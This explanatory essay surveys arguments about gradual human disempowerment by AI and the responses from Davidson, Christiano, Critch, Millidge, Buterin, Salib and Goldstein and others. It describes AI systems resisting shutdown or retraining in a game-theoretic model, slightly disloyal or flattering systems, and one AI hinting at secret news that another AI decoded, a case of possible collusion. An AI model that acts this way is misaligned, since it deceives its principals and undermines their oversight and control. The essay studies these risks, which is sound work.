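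Soldiers and police restrain a government because they can refuse orders, overthrow it or stand aside while others do. A ruler who mistreats the population also risks angering the families of the security forces. An AI system refuses only what its training or instructions lead it to refuse. Automated surveillance could also identify the organisers of a protest before it began, which would weaken the threat of revolt that has restrained even dictators.

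Officials and judges use their own judgement when they apply general laws to particular people. If AI systems drafted and interpreted most laws, the law could become too complicated for anyone to understand without an AI system's help. Elections could continue, but replacing a minister would change less than it does now if ministers asked AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law meant.

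Such a state might look well run, with less crime, less petty corruption and quicker services, and citizens would have little reason to complain at first. Governments would have strong reasons to build it, because rival states would be automating and AI systems cost less than officials. Unlike officials, AI systems under a government's control do not build their own power bases or resist an order out of conviction, so replacing officials with them appeals to rulers and removes a check on their power.

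### Why the three systems may fail to correct one another

People normally expect governments to restrain companies, and public opinion to restrain governments. If one of these systems stopped serving people, the others might correct it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that influence between the systems can serve any purpose. Tobacco companies spent money for decades to sway legislators and the public. Similarly, a company that profits from replacing workers can use some of that profit to lobby against limits on automation. States have also used their control of information to justify seizing their citizens' property.

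Repairing one system can also put more strain on another. The main example in *Gradual Disempowerment* is state redistribution. Suppose an accountant earns 40,000 a year and pays 12,000 in tax. AI systems then take over accounting and most other jobs. The government taxes the AI companies and pays every adult 28,000 a year, so the accountant can spend as much as before.

The accountant has still lost leverage over the government. Previously, if a million people like her had stopped working, the government would have lost 12 billion a year in tax. Now it would lose nothing, and it could threaten to stop their payments. Redistribution has restored people's incomes by making them dependent on the state when it has fewer reasons of its own to serve them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden of alignment from the economy to the state.

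Without the payments, however, she would have neither income nor leverage, so the example is hardly a reason to oppose them. It does make the vote more important, because voting would be one of her few remaining ways to protect them. The government could give people shares in AI companies instead of a monthly payment. Shares are harder to take away quietly, but their owners would still rely on courts and legislators to prevent confiscation.

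The same problem arises in culture. A government could protect people from manipulative AI-made media by regulating what they see, but this would give it more control over how citizens understand the world, including how they judge the government. Giving voters more direct power over the state would help restrain it, but would also make it more vulnerable to anyone who could manipulate voters.

### The intelligence curse

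Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a related argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays. The name refers to the resource curse, the tendency of some countries with valuable oil or minerals to neglect their people because the rulers can live on the revenue. Drago and Laine expect AI that can do nearly all human work to have a similar effect on governments and companies, which would get their income from machines and have little reason to invest in people. They think companies would first stop hiring junior staff, then replace more senior employees and finally the executives.

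Drago and Laine mainly worry that powerful people would no longer have a reason to share their wealth or power. Kulveit and colleagues also fear that the powerful would themselves lose control, as competition forced them to delegate more and more. Spreading ownership of AI widely would therefore solve much of the problem that Drago and Laine describe. It might do less to prevent the loss of control, since a million small owners can face the same pressure to delegate as one large owner.

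Drago and Laine therefore recommend AI that helps people do more instead of replacing them, and they want as many people as possible to have access to it. They also want to strengthen democratic institutions and to defend against AI disasters without giving a few organisations control of the technology.

### Four kinds of remedy

Kulveit and colleagues say that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. They divide the possible responses into four groups: measuring the problem, limiting AI's influence, strengthening people's influence, and learning how to align whole societies.

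Researchers would start with statistics that governments do not usually collect, such as AI's share of the economy, counted separately from labour and capital. They could also track how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much money these systems spend without supervision, and what proportion of popular media they produce. In politics, the complexity of new laws could roughly indicate whether citizens can still understand them. Some of these figures would be hard to interpret. If a manager approves every recommendation an AI system makes, for example, a survey might count the decisions as human because the manager formally made them.

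Governments could limit AI's influence by requiring that humans make critical decisions, restricting what AI systems may own, and taxing the revenue they generate. Such rules give up some of the benefits of AI, so companies would have an incentive to evade them, and the larger the benefits, the stronger the incentive. If only one country adopted strict limits, it might also fall behind, leaving the strongest economies in the countries whose people had the least power. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits to be useful, but mostly as stopgaps.

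The proposals for strengthening people's influence include making democratic procedures faster and more representative, and requiring that people be able to understand what AI systems produce in law and science. People could also have AI delegates that argue for their interests at the speed of the systems they deal with. Better forecasting would help citizens see where a policy was leading while they could still reverse it, and collective bargaining tools would help them act on what they saw.

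The last group is closer to a research programme than a remedy. Kulveit and colleagues use "ecosystem alignment" for the problem of keeping human values and agency in a society of many interacting people, institutions and AI systems. Even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked, the combined result might serve nobody well. They suggest borrowing from ecology, institutional economics and the study of complex systems, but say nobody yet has a convincing picture of what success would look like.

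Most of the practical measures work better if people adopt them early. A union can demand a say over automation while its members can still stop production, and voters can protect a right more easily while the government still needs their taxes. The lack of a complete plan is therefore a weak reason to delay, although it does suggest that no single measure will be enough.

### Objections

In *Gradual Empowerment?*, published on Marginal Revolution in February 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen calls this one of the smarter arguments he has seen but remains far from convinced. He observes that, with or without AI, an individual has almost no bargaining power against a whole society united against them, but societies hardly ever unite this way except against extreme criminals. He sees no real argument that AI systems would unite against humanity either, and thinks those in China and America are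 especially unlikely to do so. Because people were already copying the Chinese model DeepSeek very cheaply, he expects many people to own AI and checks and balances to last.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies, governments and individuals can cause gradual disempowerment just by following their own incentives, even if AI systems don't collude. A person with no money can end up homeless in a city full of competing landlords, because none of them gains by offering a free room. Similarly, competition between employers protects workers only while employers want their labour. Cowen's point about ownership is stronger, because someone who owns productive AI still has something to offer, and competition among buyers would help them. Whether most people will own enough of it matters more here than whether AI systems cooperate.

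Cowen also asks when humans were ever in control. Markets have supported slavery and human trafficking, and states have persecuted citizens whose work and taxes they needed. Need can even motivate cruelty, since a landowner who depends on serfs has a reason to stop them from leaving. Kulveit and colleagues claim that dependence has limited how badly institutions could treat people before collapsing, not that existing institutions are just or satisfy everyone.

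That limit could be worth keeping even if it has often been very low. But the doubt weakens the inference from past to future. If dependence was never enough to secure good treatment, then laws, moral beliefs and political struggle must explain some of the progress, and these would not disappear as soon as machines took over the work. The argument is strongest if these protections themselves relied on people's power to strike, withhold taxes or refuse to fight, and so would be unlikely to outlast it.

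In a more recent criticism, *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual scenarios count only the feedback that makes the problem worse and leave out feedback that would slow it down. These scenarios show societies sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička thinks people would organise for and against AI, countries would take different paths, and some trends would reverse. Politicians and the public would also respond to what they believed AI meant for them, whether or not they were right. The expectation of very powerful AI could therefore cause a political upheaval before such AI existed, just as a bank can fail because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. Jedlička calls a sudden change of this kind a "social singularity".

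Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but mostly as something that economic and political incentives would overcome. Jedlička is right that this makes the path they describe look smoother than history usually is. But conflict can end badly for ordinary people. A government could use unrest as a reason to automate its police, and a company might respond to a strike by replacing the strikers sooner. Jedlička's emphasis on expectations is more encouraging, because people who foresee losing their bargaining power can act while they still have it.

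### What 272 experts expected

The best available survey of expert opinion on these risks is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The researchers questioned 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

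Participants rated only those of the 24 risks in which they claimed expertise, and 127 people rated loss of human agency and autonomy. For each risk, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy. Participants made one set of estimates assuming no additional measures against AI risks, and another assuming that governments and companies took pragmatic, cost-effective measures.

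With pragmatic measures, the average estimate of catastrophic harm was above 5% for every risk, but above 10% for only five: dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. The estimate for loss of human agency was therefore between 5% and 10%. For power centralisation, the estimate was 18% without new measures and 11% with them. For competitive races between developers or states, it fell from about 17% to 7%, which suggests that the panel thought even modest measures could greatly reduce that risk.

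These figures are a poor test of gradual disempowerment. Saeri and colleagues defined loss of agency mainly as people delegating key decisions to AI, feeling disempowered and losing mental abilities, so the category barely covers whether states would still need their citizens. Five years is also short for a gradual process. Kulveit and colleagues quote an essay in which Critch gave a 50% chance that humanity would slowly cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction, but placed most of that risk between 2030 and 2040.

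The panel may also have been more worried than other experts, since its members chose to take part. Specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Saeri and colleagues cite *Gradual Disempowerment* when discussing why some risks persist despite pragmatic measures, so their interpretation is not independent support for that paper.

The experts rated AI users and the general public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks. They assigned most of the responsibility for reducing those risks to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the research team's summary, adds that safeguards built into AI models may not be enough to address the replacement of human labour, and suggests labour protections and competition policy as well.

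Participants who commented on loss of agency disagreed about who should act. One held users primarily responsible because they choose what to delegate. This participant put the chance of catastrophe at 10% without new measures and 5% with pragmatic ones. Another held developers primarily responsible, since their designs determine how much control users keep. A third expected the problem to be badly neglected until 2030, even though the worst outcomes might be preventable only before then.

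## The view that people who own loyal AI systems stay in control

Workers lose bargaining power when machines replace them, but the machines still have owners. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson (2025) argues that Kulveit and colleagues give these owners too little attention. If AI systems do what their owners want, the owners receive the income, can ask the systems for an honest account of where events are heading, and can agree with one another to change course. Davidson therefore thinks power concentration is the more likely danger, with most people losing influence to a few others.

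Davidson guesses that the disempowerment of all humans, in a world that has solved alignment, is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Someone who gave those outcomes a 20% chance would give total disempowerment 2%. Davidson made this guess after a couple of days' thinking, without a calculation.

### Income, advice and a small number of leaders

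If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to whoever owns capital, and the owners are people. AI systems might come to earn wages, but developers can quickly add more systems, so competition would push those wages down towards the cost of running them. Governments could also tax the wages. If AI systems received 60% of all income and people 40%, a 50% tax on the AI systems' income, paid out to people, would raise people's share to 70%.

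People with money would also remain the main buyers of culture, even if AI systems produced most of it. Davidson accepts that some media will exploit human weaknesses, as some apps already do, but argues that people who fall for it will visibly do badly and that others will copy those who are flourishing.

Davidson finds it hardest to believe that political leaders and the heads of AI companies would lose control. There are perhaps a few dozen of them, and truthful AI advisers could warn them that they were about to lose everything because of their rivalry. A participant in a 2021 discussion of Critch's work noted that the United States, its NATO allies and Japan then produced over $40 trillion of the world's $130 trillion in annual output, and China over $14 trillion. Such powers have regulated companies and invaded small countries for much weaker reasons than preventing human extinction.

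Davidson suggests that because gradual disempowerment would happen slowly, most of the work on it should wait until the problem is easier to see and better AI can help. That advice suits owners better than workers, because owners expect to have power later, while workers' leverage may shrink every year.

Davidson also tries to make the best case against his own view. In his scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their systems for customers. The systems don't seek power, but they spend part of their effort on worthless aims of their own. Customers prefer AI that flatters them and treat warnings as attacks. Countries fail to reach an agreement because neither will let the other's AI systems inspect its training data and code. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use systems that keep more than 99% of the value they create.

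Davidson finds this story more convincing than he expected, but still unlikely. It requires AI systems to stay slightly disloyal for decades, even though companies could set millions of them to work on fixing the problem. In another version, developers know how to build truthful AI but choose not to sell it because its answers embarrass them. This version exposes a weak point in Davidson's main argument, because even if alignment research succeeds, owners will get honest advice only if someone chooses to provide it.

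### Where a loyal company would turn on its shareholders

In 2021, Christiano raised a similar doubt with Critch about the Production Web, Critch's story of automated companies that end up destroying what people need to live. Christiano agreed that a company run by loyal AI would automate fully, trade as fast as its rivals and reinvest as much as they did. He then asked which of its decisions would harm its shareholders. A system that could secure steel and electricity for a factory could put the same effort into securing food and oxygen for its owners. If it predicted a disaster, it could also warn the board.

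Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. He gave the example of 0.9999, which is close to 1 but becomes practically zero when multiplied by itself a million times. Similarly, a small departure from the owners' wishes could matter a great deal if it compounded over a million decisions. The comparison assumes that nobody corrects the errors. Critch thinks competition would weaken that correction, as boards let their automated executives skip the meetings that keep them aligned.

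Christiano called such an executive plainly misaligned. Someone who takes another person's property and gives it back only when the owner checks every day is not serving the owner. The disagreement is partly about the word "aligned" and partly about how much work checking takes. If a small team can check a system in two days and companies still skip the check to save time, the main problem is competition, and Critch is right to want agreements between companies. If checking takes as much work as training the system did, the more urgent task is to build systems that stay loyal with less supervision.

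They also disagreed about how much a company loses by caring about people. Christiano thought the loss was tiny, even over very long periods. Critch agreed about the long run, but feared that reckless actors who wanted only more resources could win early. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology over this century until humanity died out. He thought there was at most about a 3% chance that a single system would take over the world.

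Another participant observed that a company could raise its share price while harming its shareholders, for example by polluting the river they drink from. An AI system told to raise the share price could do the same, so even wealthy owners need systems that serve their other interests as well as their investments.

### Copying a rival's strategy

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) gives a more general reason to expect owners to keep their position. Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources through loyal AI systems, and a disloyal rival system controls the other 1%. The people's share is then equivalent to 99 parts, each as large as the rival's. If the rival gains influence by buying chips or founding companies, the loyal systems can do the same with each part. All 100 parts should then do about equally well on average, so people should keep about 99%. The owners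 don't need to understand the strategy, as long as their systems are as capable as the rival's and use the gains for the owners' benefit.

The argument fails if the two sides differ in a way that copying can't remove:

- Loyal AI may be slower, weaker or more expensive than disloyal AI.
- People may spend their wealth on living well while the rival reinvests everything.
- People need food and clean air. A rival that needs neither can threaten both, and may survive a war that its opponents would not.
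- Someone may persuade owners to act against their own interests, and a system that defers to its owner may carry out the mistake.
- Some owners may not try to keep control, or may hand their resources to a disloyal system because they think it deserves them.
- A rival may have a secret, a head start or access to an investment that others can't legally buy.
- One decision may settle the matter for everyone. Davidson gives the example of a vote on how to use the resources of space, where a minority can't copy the majority's strategy.

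Some of these differences matter less than they seem. Suppose people spend more than the rival, so that the ratio of their holdings to the rival's falls by 1% a year. If they started with 99% of the total, they would still have about 97% after a century, because the rival began with so little. Their share would take about 460 years to fall to half. They would lose it much faster if their wealth passed to the rival.

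### How ownership can leak away

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Beren Millidge expects this faster kind of loss. He compares future human owners with Europe's landowning aristocrats, who owned most of the capital and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began. Within one or two centuries they were a minor force at best.

One reason was that land stopped being the most valuable kind of capital. Factories and railways brought much higher returns, and industrialists who had started with little soon overtook the landowners. Aristocrats would have found it hard to protect themselves by investing in everything, because much of the growth in such a period comes from new companies that outsiders can't easily buy into.

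AI companies have posed the same difficulty. A reader of Davidson's post pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their AI advisers were. Anthropic's shares did not begin trading on the stock market until November 2026. They fell below their first-day price about a week later, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*.

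Owners also struggle to charge the full value of what they own. Suppose a landowner who knows farming rents out a field for 100 a year, the most a farmer could pay. An industrialist who knows that a factory there would earn 1,000 pays the 100 and keeps 900. To capture all the gains, the landowner would have to know what the site was worth to each possible tenant. Millidge expects AI systems to build up wealth of their own through gaps like this. Company managers also know far more about the business than its investors do, and AI managers would widen that difference even where people keep legal ownership.

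Suppose the systems that manage people's wealth divert enough of it to shrink the owners' share of the economy by 1% each year. Owners who began with everything would have a share of 0.99ᵗ after t years, which is about 61% after 50 years and 37% after 100. They might hardly notice the loss, because if the economy grew by 10% a year, they would still be about 71 times richer after the first 50 years.

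How much owners keep depends heavily on the size of the leak. At 0.1% a year, they would keep about 90% after a century, while at 5% they would have 8% left after 50 years. New owners also displace old ones faster when the economy grows quickly. If 1% leaked away each month, the owners' share would fall to 61% in just over four years.

Owners could also recover some of the loss. If governments took 5% of the diverted wealth each year and returned it to the original owners, the owners' share would settle at about 83%, where the 1% of their holdings lost each year would match the 5% of diverted wealth returned. A fairly modest tax could therefore stop the decline, provided the state could still find the wealth and collect the tax.

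Millidge and Davidson reach different conclusions partly because they imagine different AI systems. Millidge considers independent agents that can keep what they earn, while Davidson assumes that each system works for an owner. One reply to the LessWrong copy of Millidge's essay applies Davidson's assumption to the aristocrats, arguing that if they had held 80% of the capital, and 80% of industrialists and workers had devoted themselves to enriching them, they would probably have kept most of that capital. Other readers disagree about whether the aristocrats lost at all, since the heirs of some noble families are still rich. But those heirs no longer run their countries, so the example supports Millidge's claim about power more than it supports any claim about living standards.

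Millidge would ban AI agents that can copy themselves, trade and pursue long-term aims without human control. He sees little commercial reason to build them, because customers want systems that follow instructions. One reader disagrees, arguing that an employee who can pursue a long-term goal is more useful than one who can't. If that also holds for AI systems, companies will keep giving them more independence, and a ban will be expensive for them to obey.

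### Loyalty to an office or to the person who holds it

In his reply to Davidson, Kulveit asks whom government AI systems would serve. If they serve the state as an institution, presidents and ministers could end up approving decisions they no longer make. If they serve the president personally, a republic becomes a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both officials and citizens to resist. The few dozen leaders Davidson describes would stay in control only in the second case, which is a severe form of the power concentration Davidson fears.

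Kulveit uses the British monarchy as an example of formal power without real power. Tax officials still collect revenue in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. People might similarly own the AI economy but have little real control over it. He also thinks Davidson relies too much on property rights and taxes, because both depend on the state continuing to enforce them.

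Davidson asks why leaders would not notice that they were losing control and change the systems' goals. A system loyal to the state's official purposes should also protect its citizens. Another reader objects that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II was deposed. The monarchy therefore shows that a title can outlast its power, but it is weak evidence that rulers will give up power without a fight.

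Culture can also change what owners want. Kulveit gives the example of people in India and Pakistan who run anonymous political accounts for small payments and have influenced Elon Musk's opinions, although he is more than ten million times richer than they are. Davidson answers that people will own the AI systems that produce culture. But companies competing for attention may use those systems to produce whatever keeps people watching, which may not be what the owners would choose for themselves.

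A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain. They could be rich and powerful for a hundred years, then leave their domains to AI systems. Truthful advisers could not prevent this, because the leaders would already know the consequences.

### People who own little

A strategy that preserves everyone's share of wealth also preserves inequality. If all investments grew seventyfold, someone with $1,000 would have $70,000 and someone with $10 million would have $700 million. Someone who started with nothing would still have nothing, and could no longer earn a living by working. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that money would buy more results than before, while people without it would lose the power their work gave them.

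Small owners may not keep their share. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* discusses the argument that larger funds can hire better managers and reach more investment opportunities, which makes ownership increasingly concentrated. Cheap AI advisers could reduce the advantage of having better managers, but they would not give small owners access to investments open only to the rich.

*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* quotes a fairly hopeful description of such a society as a much richer, more unequal and more static Norway. AI replaces oil as the source of wealth, and everyone lives well. Ambitious people can compete for status among friends and neighbours, but those without much capital have no chance of affecting the wider world. In the terms of Kulveit and colleagues, this is relative disempowerment for most people.

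Davidson's remedy is to make everyone an owner. The state would tax AI, give each person some money, and require them to invest it and spend only the income. For example, a $400,000 endowment with a 5% annual return would pay $20,000 a year. Davidson thinks this would make people less dependent on the state than yearly payments would, since the income would continue without new transfers.

Owning loyal AI systems would still leave people more exposed than workers are now. One of Davidson's readers observes that someone who can still work will not starve if she loses her savings, but a pensioner who loses a pension might. Davidson also suggests giving everyone an AI system that represents their political interests. This could help people understand and debate proposed laws, but it would not replace the leverage they once had from being able to withhold their work.

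### Whether handing over decisions reduces agency

Davidson thinks that failing to hand decisions to aligned AI could be a grave mistake. Humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and keeping them in charge could become like letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. A better decision-maker that shared people's aims could give them more of what they wanted and so increase their effective control.

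This view is convincing when people set the aim, can judge the result and can reverse the decision. A patient who asks an AI system to compare treatments is better able to choose between them. A town council that lets a system write its budget may also gain at first, because the councillors can spend their time debating what the town needs. But if nobody on the council can draw up or assess a budget after 20 years, the councillors can't in practice do without the system, even though they have the right to dismiss it. They may also have stopped debating what the town needs, because the system's suggestions were always sensible. The town could then be well run and still have lost agency, even though the system stayed loyal.

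In November 2026 this question became a public dispute between AI companies. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The article also included past remarks by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, who had said that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, but that in many cases they should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI argued publicly for keeping people in control.

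Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. As Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He said gains in efficiency or security would never justify giving up self-determination or legitimate government, and accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

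Amodei's distinction is clear for a car, whose passenger still chooses the destination, but less clear for a system that distributes economic resources, a possibility Amodei raised in a 2024 essay. Each payment is a task, but together the payments make up a large part of government. Williams argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026) that it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz finds in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) that Amodei's answer is consistent with his earlier public statements. Mowshowitz considers the original accusation uncharitable, since people already let AI systems make some decisions whenever they use them to write software.

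Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, objects to handing control to an AI, even one that turns out to be kind. She asks what democracy would mean in a society that no longer chose its own direction, and when most of humanity would have agreed to this. She quotes Scott Alexander's contrary view that he would rather let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction if people had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. Even if everyone knew the AI was good, Teslo's question about consent would remain, because the people who build and approve such a system would be deciding for everyone else, perhaps permanently.

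Many people in the industry may expect a handover without wanting one. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this expectation a "silent consensus". The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he thinks people share it because they believe the outcome is inevitable, not because they agree it is good. Mowshowitz thinks the companies have no workable alternative. The only plan he knows of that would avoid a handover without being at least as bad is not building superintelligence.

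OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes a limit that stops short of this. It supports building smarter AI but says there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Competition would make it hard for a company or country to keep such a limit alone.

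## The view that rival powers limit one another and learn to cooperate

Competition makes it hard for a company to restrain itself, but also to dominate its rivals. Some writers think the second effect matters more to ordinary people. They expect rivals of similar strength to block one another's worst plans, and some also expect AI systems to learn to cooperate under competition, as humans did.

### What used to keep power dispersed

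Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues for dispersed power in his December 2025 essay *Balance of power*. He thinks government, business and mass movements all need limits. A government can imprison its critics, a company can make itself impossible to avoid, and a crowd can ruin whoever it turns against.

Buterin worries that growth favours whoever is already large. Suppose one company has twice the resources of another, and its size brings a small advantage, such as cheaper supplies. Next year it may have 2.02 times as much. If the ratio kept rising by 1% a year, it would reach 5.4 after a century.

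Two things used to slow this process. Large organisations are costly to run because they need layers of managers, who have aims of their own. Know-how also spreads as employees join rivals and engineers take products apart. If copying removed 2% of the larger company's lead each year, it would offset the growth in this example, and the company would stay twice its rival's size. If secrecy cut the rate of copying to 1%, the lead would widen without limit.

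Automation weakens the first brake, because a company that replaces staff with software has fewer people to coordinate. Closed software weakens the second, because people who use a program on a company's servers see only the results and can't open it up as they could a machine they had bought.

Buterin therefore wants governments to mandate diffusion, meaning the spread of technology and know-how beyond the organisations that develop them. Laws could, for example, ban contracts that keep staff from joining a competitor, or require companies to let rival products connect to theirs. People can also build such connections without the company's permission, a practice called adversarial interoperability.

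AI know-how still spreads quickly, as the short lag between leading closed models and comparable open-weight ones suggests. But running these models takes chips and electricity, so the spread of know-how would only partly disperse power.

### Making dispersed power safe

Spreading a dangerous technology also increases the number of people who can misuse it. Suppose every laboratory able to make a deadly virus has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of releasing it. With ten such laboratories, the chance of at least one release in a year is about 1%. With a thousand, it is 63%. Buterin proposes developing defensive technology as the dangerous technology spreads. If better air filters and faster vaccines stopped 99 of every 100 releases from spreading, a thousand laboratories would be about as dangerous as ten without those defences. The plan depends on defence keeping up with attack, and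 nobody knows whether it can in biology.

Defence has a better record in some areas of computer security. In *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds research on decentralised AI, cites seL4, the core of an operating system. seL4 gives each program access only to what its task requires, so someone who breaks into one part can't take over the rest. Mathematical proofs confirm that the parts stay separate, and systems built on seL4 withstood an attack exercise run by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

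Duettmann accepts that a world of many powers risks attacks by small groups, attempted takeovers and multipolar traps. She thinks people have paid too little attention to the dangers of a single power. Such a power could fix one set of values permanently. Ambitious and ruthless people would fight to control it, because there would be nothing else worth controlling. Its mistakes would affect everyone, and fewer outsiders would test its AI systems for deception.

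Trying to create such a power could also start a war. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of the book *Gaming the Future*, points out that several states already have nuclear weapons. If one of them believed, even wrongly, that a rival's AI was about to take over the world, it would have a reason to strike first.

### Extending voluntary cooperation to AI systems

*Gaming the Future* proposes bringing AI systems into the arrangements that already let people with different aims deal with one another, such as contracts, property and reputation. *Welcome New Players* describes civilisation as a superintelligence that already serves human interests, because it solves problems nobody could solve alone and increasingly does so through voluntary exchange. This description is more generous than that of Stross, who sees similar institutions as machines that escaped control.

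The chapter takes the US Constitution as its model, which sets institutions against one another and accepts slow government in order to avoid tyranny. Under this approach, nobody needs to give AI systems perfect values. An AI system that seeks more resources does no harm if it can get them only by offering something others freely accept. Many specialised AI services would each do a limited job, so no single system would need to be able to do everything.

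But people can freely accept trades that harm them. Suppose an app pays its users $5 a month to read their messages. Each user may think this is a good deal. But messages also reveal things about the people who receive them, so those who refuse lose privacy with every friend who accepts. Eventually refusing protects very little, and the last holdouts may as well take the money. The users may all wish that nobody had sold, even though every sale was voluntary.

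AI systems may also be better than people at making deals. *Welcome New Players* describes an experiment in which researchers gave an AI system bad inside news about Microsoft and told it to keep the news secret. When asked about the shares, it mentioned clouds on the horizon. Human readers missed the hint, but a second AI system understood it and changed its investment advice. Systems that can signal to each other might collude against their customers. AI agents that can read each other's code could make binding promises that people can't match, and *Welcome New Players* warns that they might "out-cooperate" humans.

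It also uses animals as a comparison, blaming human cruelty towards them on the lack of any voluntary framework between species. People have a chance to set up such a framework with AI systems before those systems become stronger, but it would have to last once the systems no longer needed people's agreement.

### Legal rights as a reason for peace

Trade could give AI systems a reason to remain peaceful. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Companies, which also aren't human, already have these rights.

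Salib and Goldstein consider AI systems that plan ahead, have partly different goals from people and are roughly as capable as humans. Such a system is legally its developer's property. If its goals overlap with the developer's by 40%, the developer will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The system can foresee this, so it has a reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model the conflict with the following payoffs, listing the humans' payoff first. "Attack" means any attempt to disempower the other side permanently, including shutting down or retraining an AI system.

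| | AI systems leave humans alone | AI systems attack |
|---|---|---|
| Humans leave AI systems alone | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| Humans attack | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, like the two insurers who drop human review. Threatening AI systems with punishment would not help, because they already expect to be shut down. A legal right not to be shut down would be unreliable, because people could not credibly promise to respect it as AI systems became more powerful.

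A contract not to destroy each other would be worthless too, because after a breach nobody would be left to sue. Salib and Goldstein instead rely on ordinary deals, such as people giving an AI system computing time in return for a cancer treatment. Each deal leaves both sides better off, and a war would end all future deals.

With these payoffs, a side does better by leaving a peaceful opponent alone than by attacking it only if trade adds more than 2,000 to each side's peaceful payoff. Even then, attacking is the better reply to an attack, because it yields 1,000 and staying peaceful yields nothing. Peace therefore still requires some trust. If trade adds 3,000, a side should stay peaceful only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. If trade adds 11,000, that threshold falls to 10%.

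The gains from trade also take time to accumulate. If trade brings each side 100 a year, each needs 20 years to gain 2,000. An AI system that expects to be able to defeat humanity in five years would expect to gain only 500 by then. Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to systems of moderate power partly for this reason. A much stronger system might need nothing from people and have no reason to fear them.

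Proponents of this view expect people to remain useful for longer than many assume, because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI system can produce 100 designs or ten inspections in an hour, while a person can produce one of either. The AI system gives up ten designs for each inspection it does, while the person gives up only one. Both gain if the AI system gives the person five designs in exchange for an inspection. This does not guarantee a living wage, because further copies of the AI system could still push pay down to what it costs to run them, as in Bostrom's scenario.

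Davidson expects human owners to stay in control because all income goes to people. Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AI systems property rights would also undermine that reason, since the systems could keep what they earned and might come to own most of the economy. They reply that a system with wealth has something to lose, so courts could use fines to deter it from fraud or violence. That makes peace more likely, but people could live in peace and still have only a tiny share of influence. The model also treats humanity as one player, so it can't show which people would receive the gains.

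Two recent papers disagree about how secure AI systems' rights should be. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that existing law balances rights against safety, so an AI system could have rights and people could still shut it down after due process. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving AI systems inalienable ownership of their weights and the computing power they need to exist, and argues that this would protect them from one another as well as from people. An off-switch protects people if their agreement with AI systems fails, but it also gives those systems less reason to rely on the agreement.

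### Why competition might produce cooperation

Beren Millidge expects human owners to lose their capital, but he is more hopeful about values. In a talk in San Diego in December 2025, he questioned Alexander's claim that competition removes everything except the drive to win. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that looks much the same everywhere, but they have not become one perfect species.

Millidge explains this partly through limits that apply to any competitor. Energy used for speed is not available for defence, so no organism can be best at everything. Each new species also creates opportunities for others, such as those that eat it.

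The most important mechanism is frequency-dependent selection, in which a trait becomes less useful as it becomes more common. When a species succeeds, selection favours neighbours that can exploit or resist it. The earlier example of firms growing at 10% and 8% a year assumed that the faster group's advantage never changed. Suppose instead that the advantage shrinks as the group grows, because rivals learn to counter its methods, and disappears once the group has 80% of the market. The slower group then keeps the other 20% indefinitely.

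An article from Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) argues that market competition can also make products more alike, as firms copy one another. Millidge's plankton example shows only that competition can preserve variety, not that any of the surviving varieties will be one that people value.

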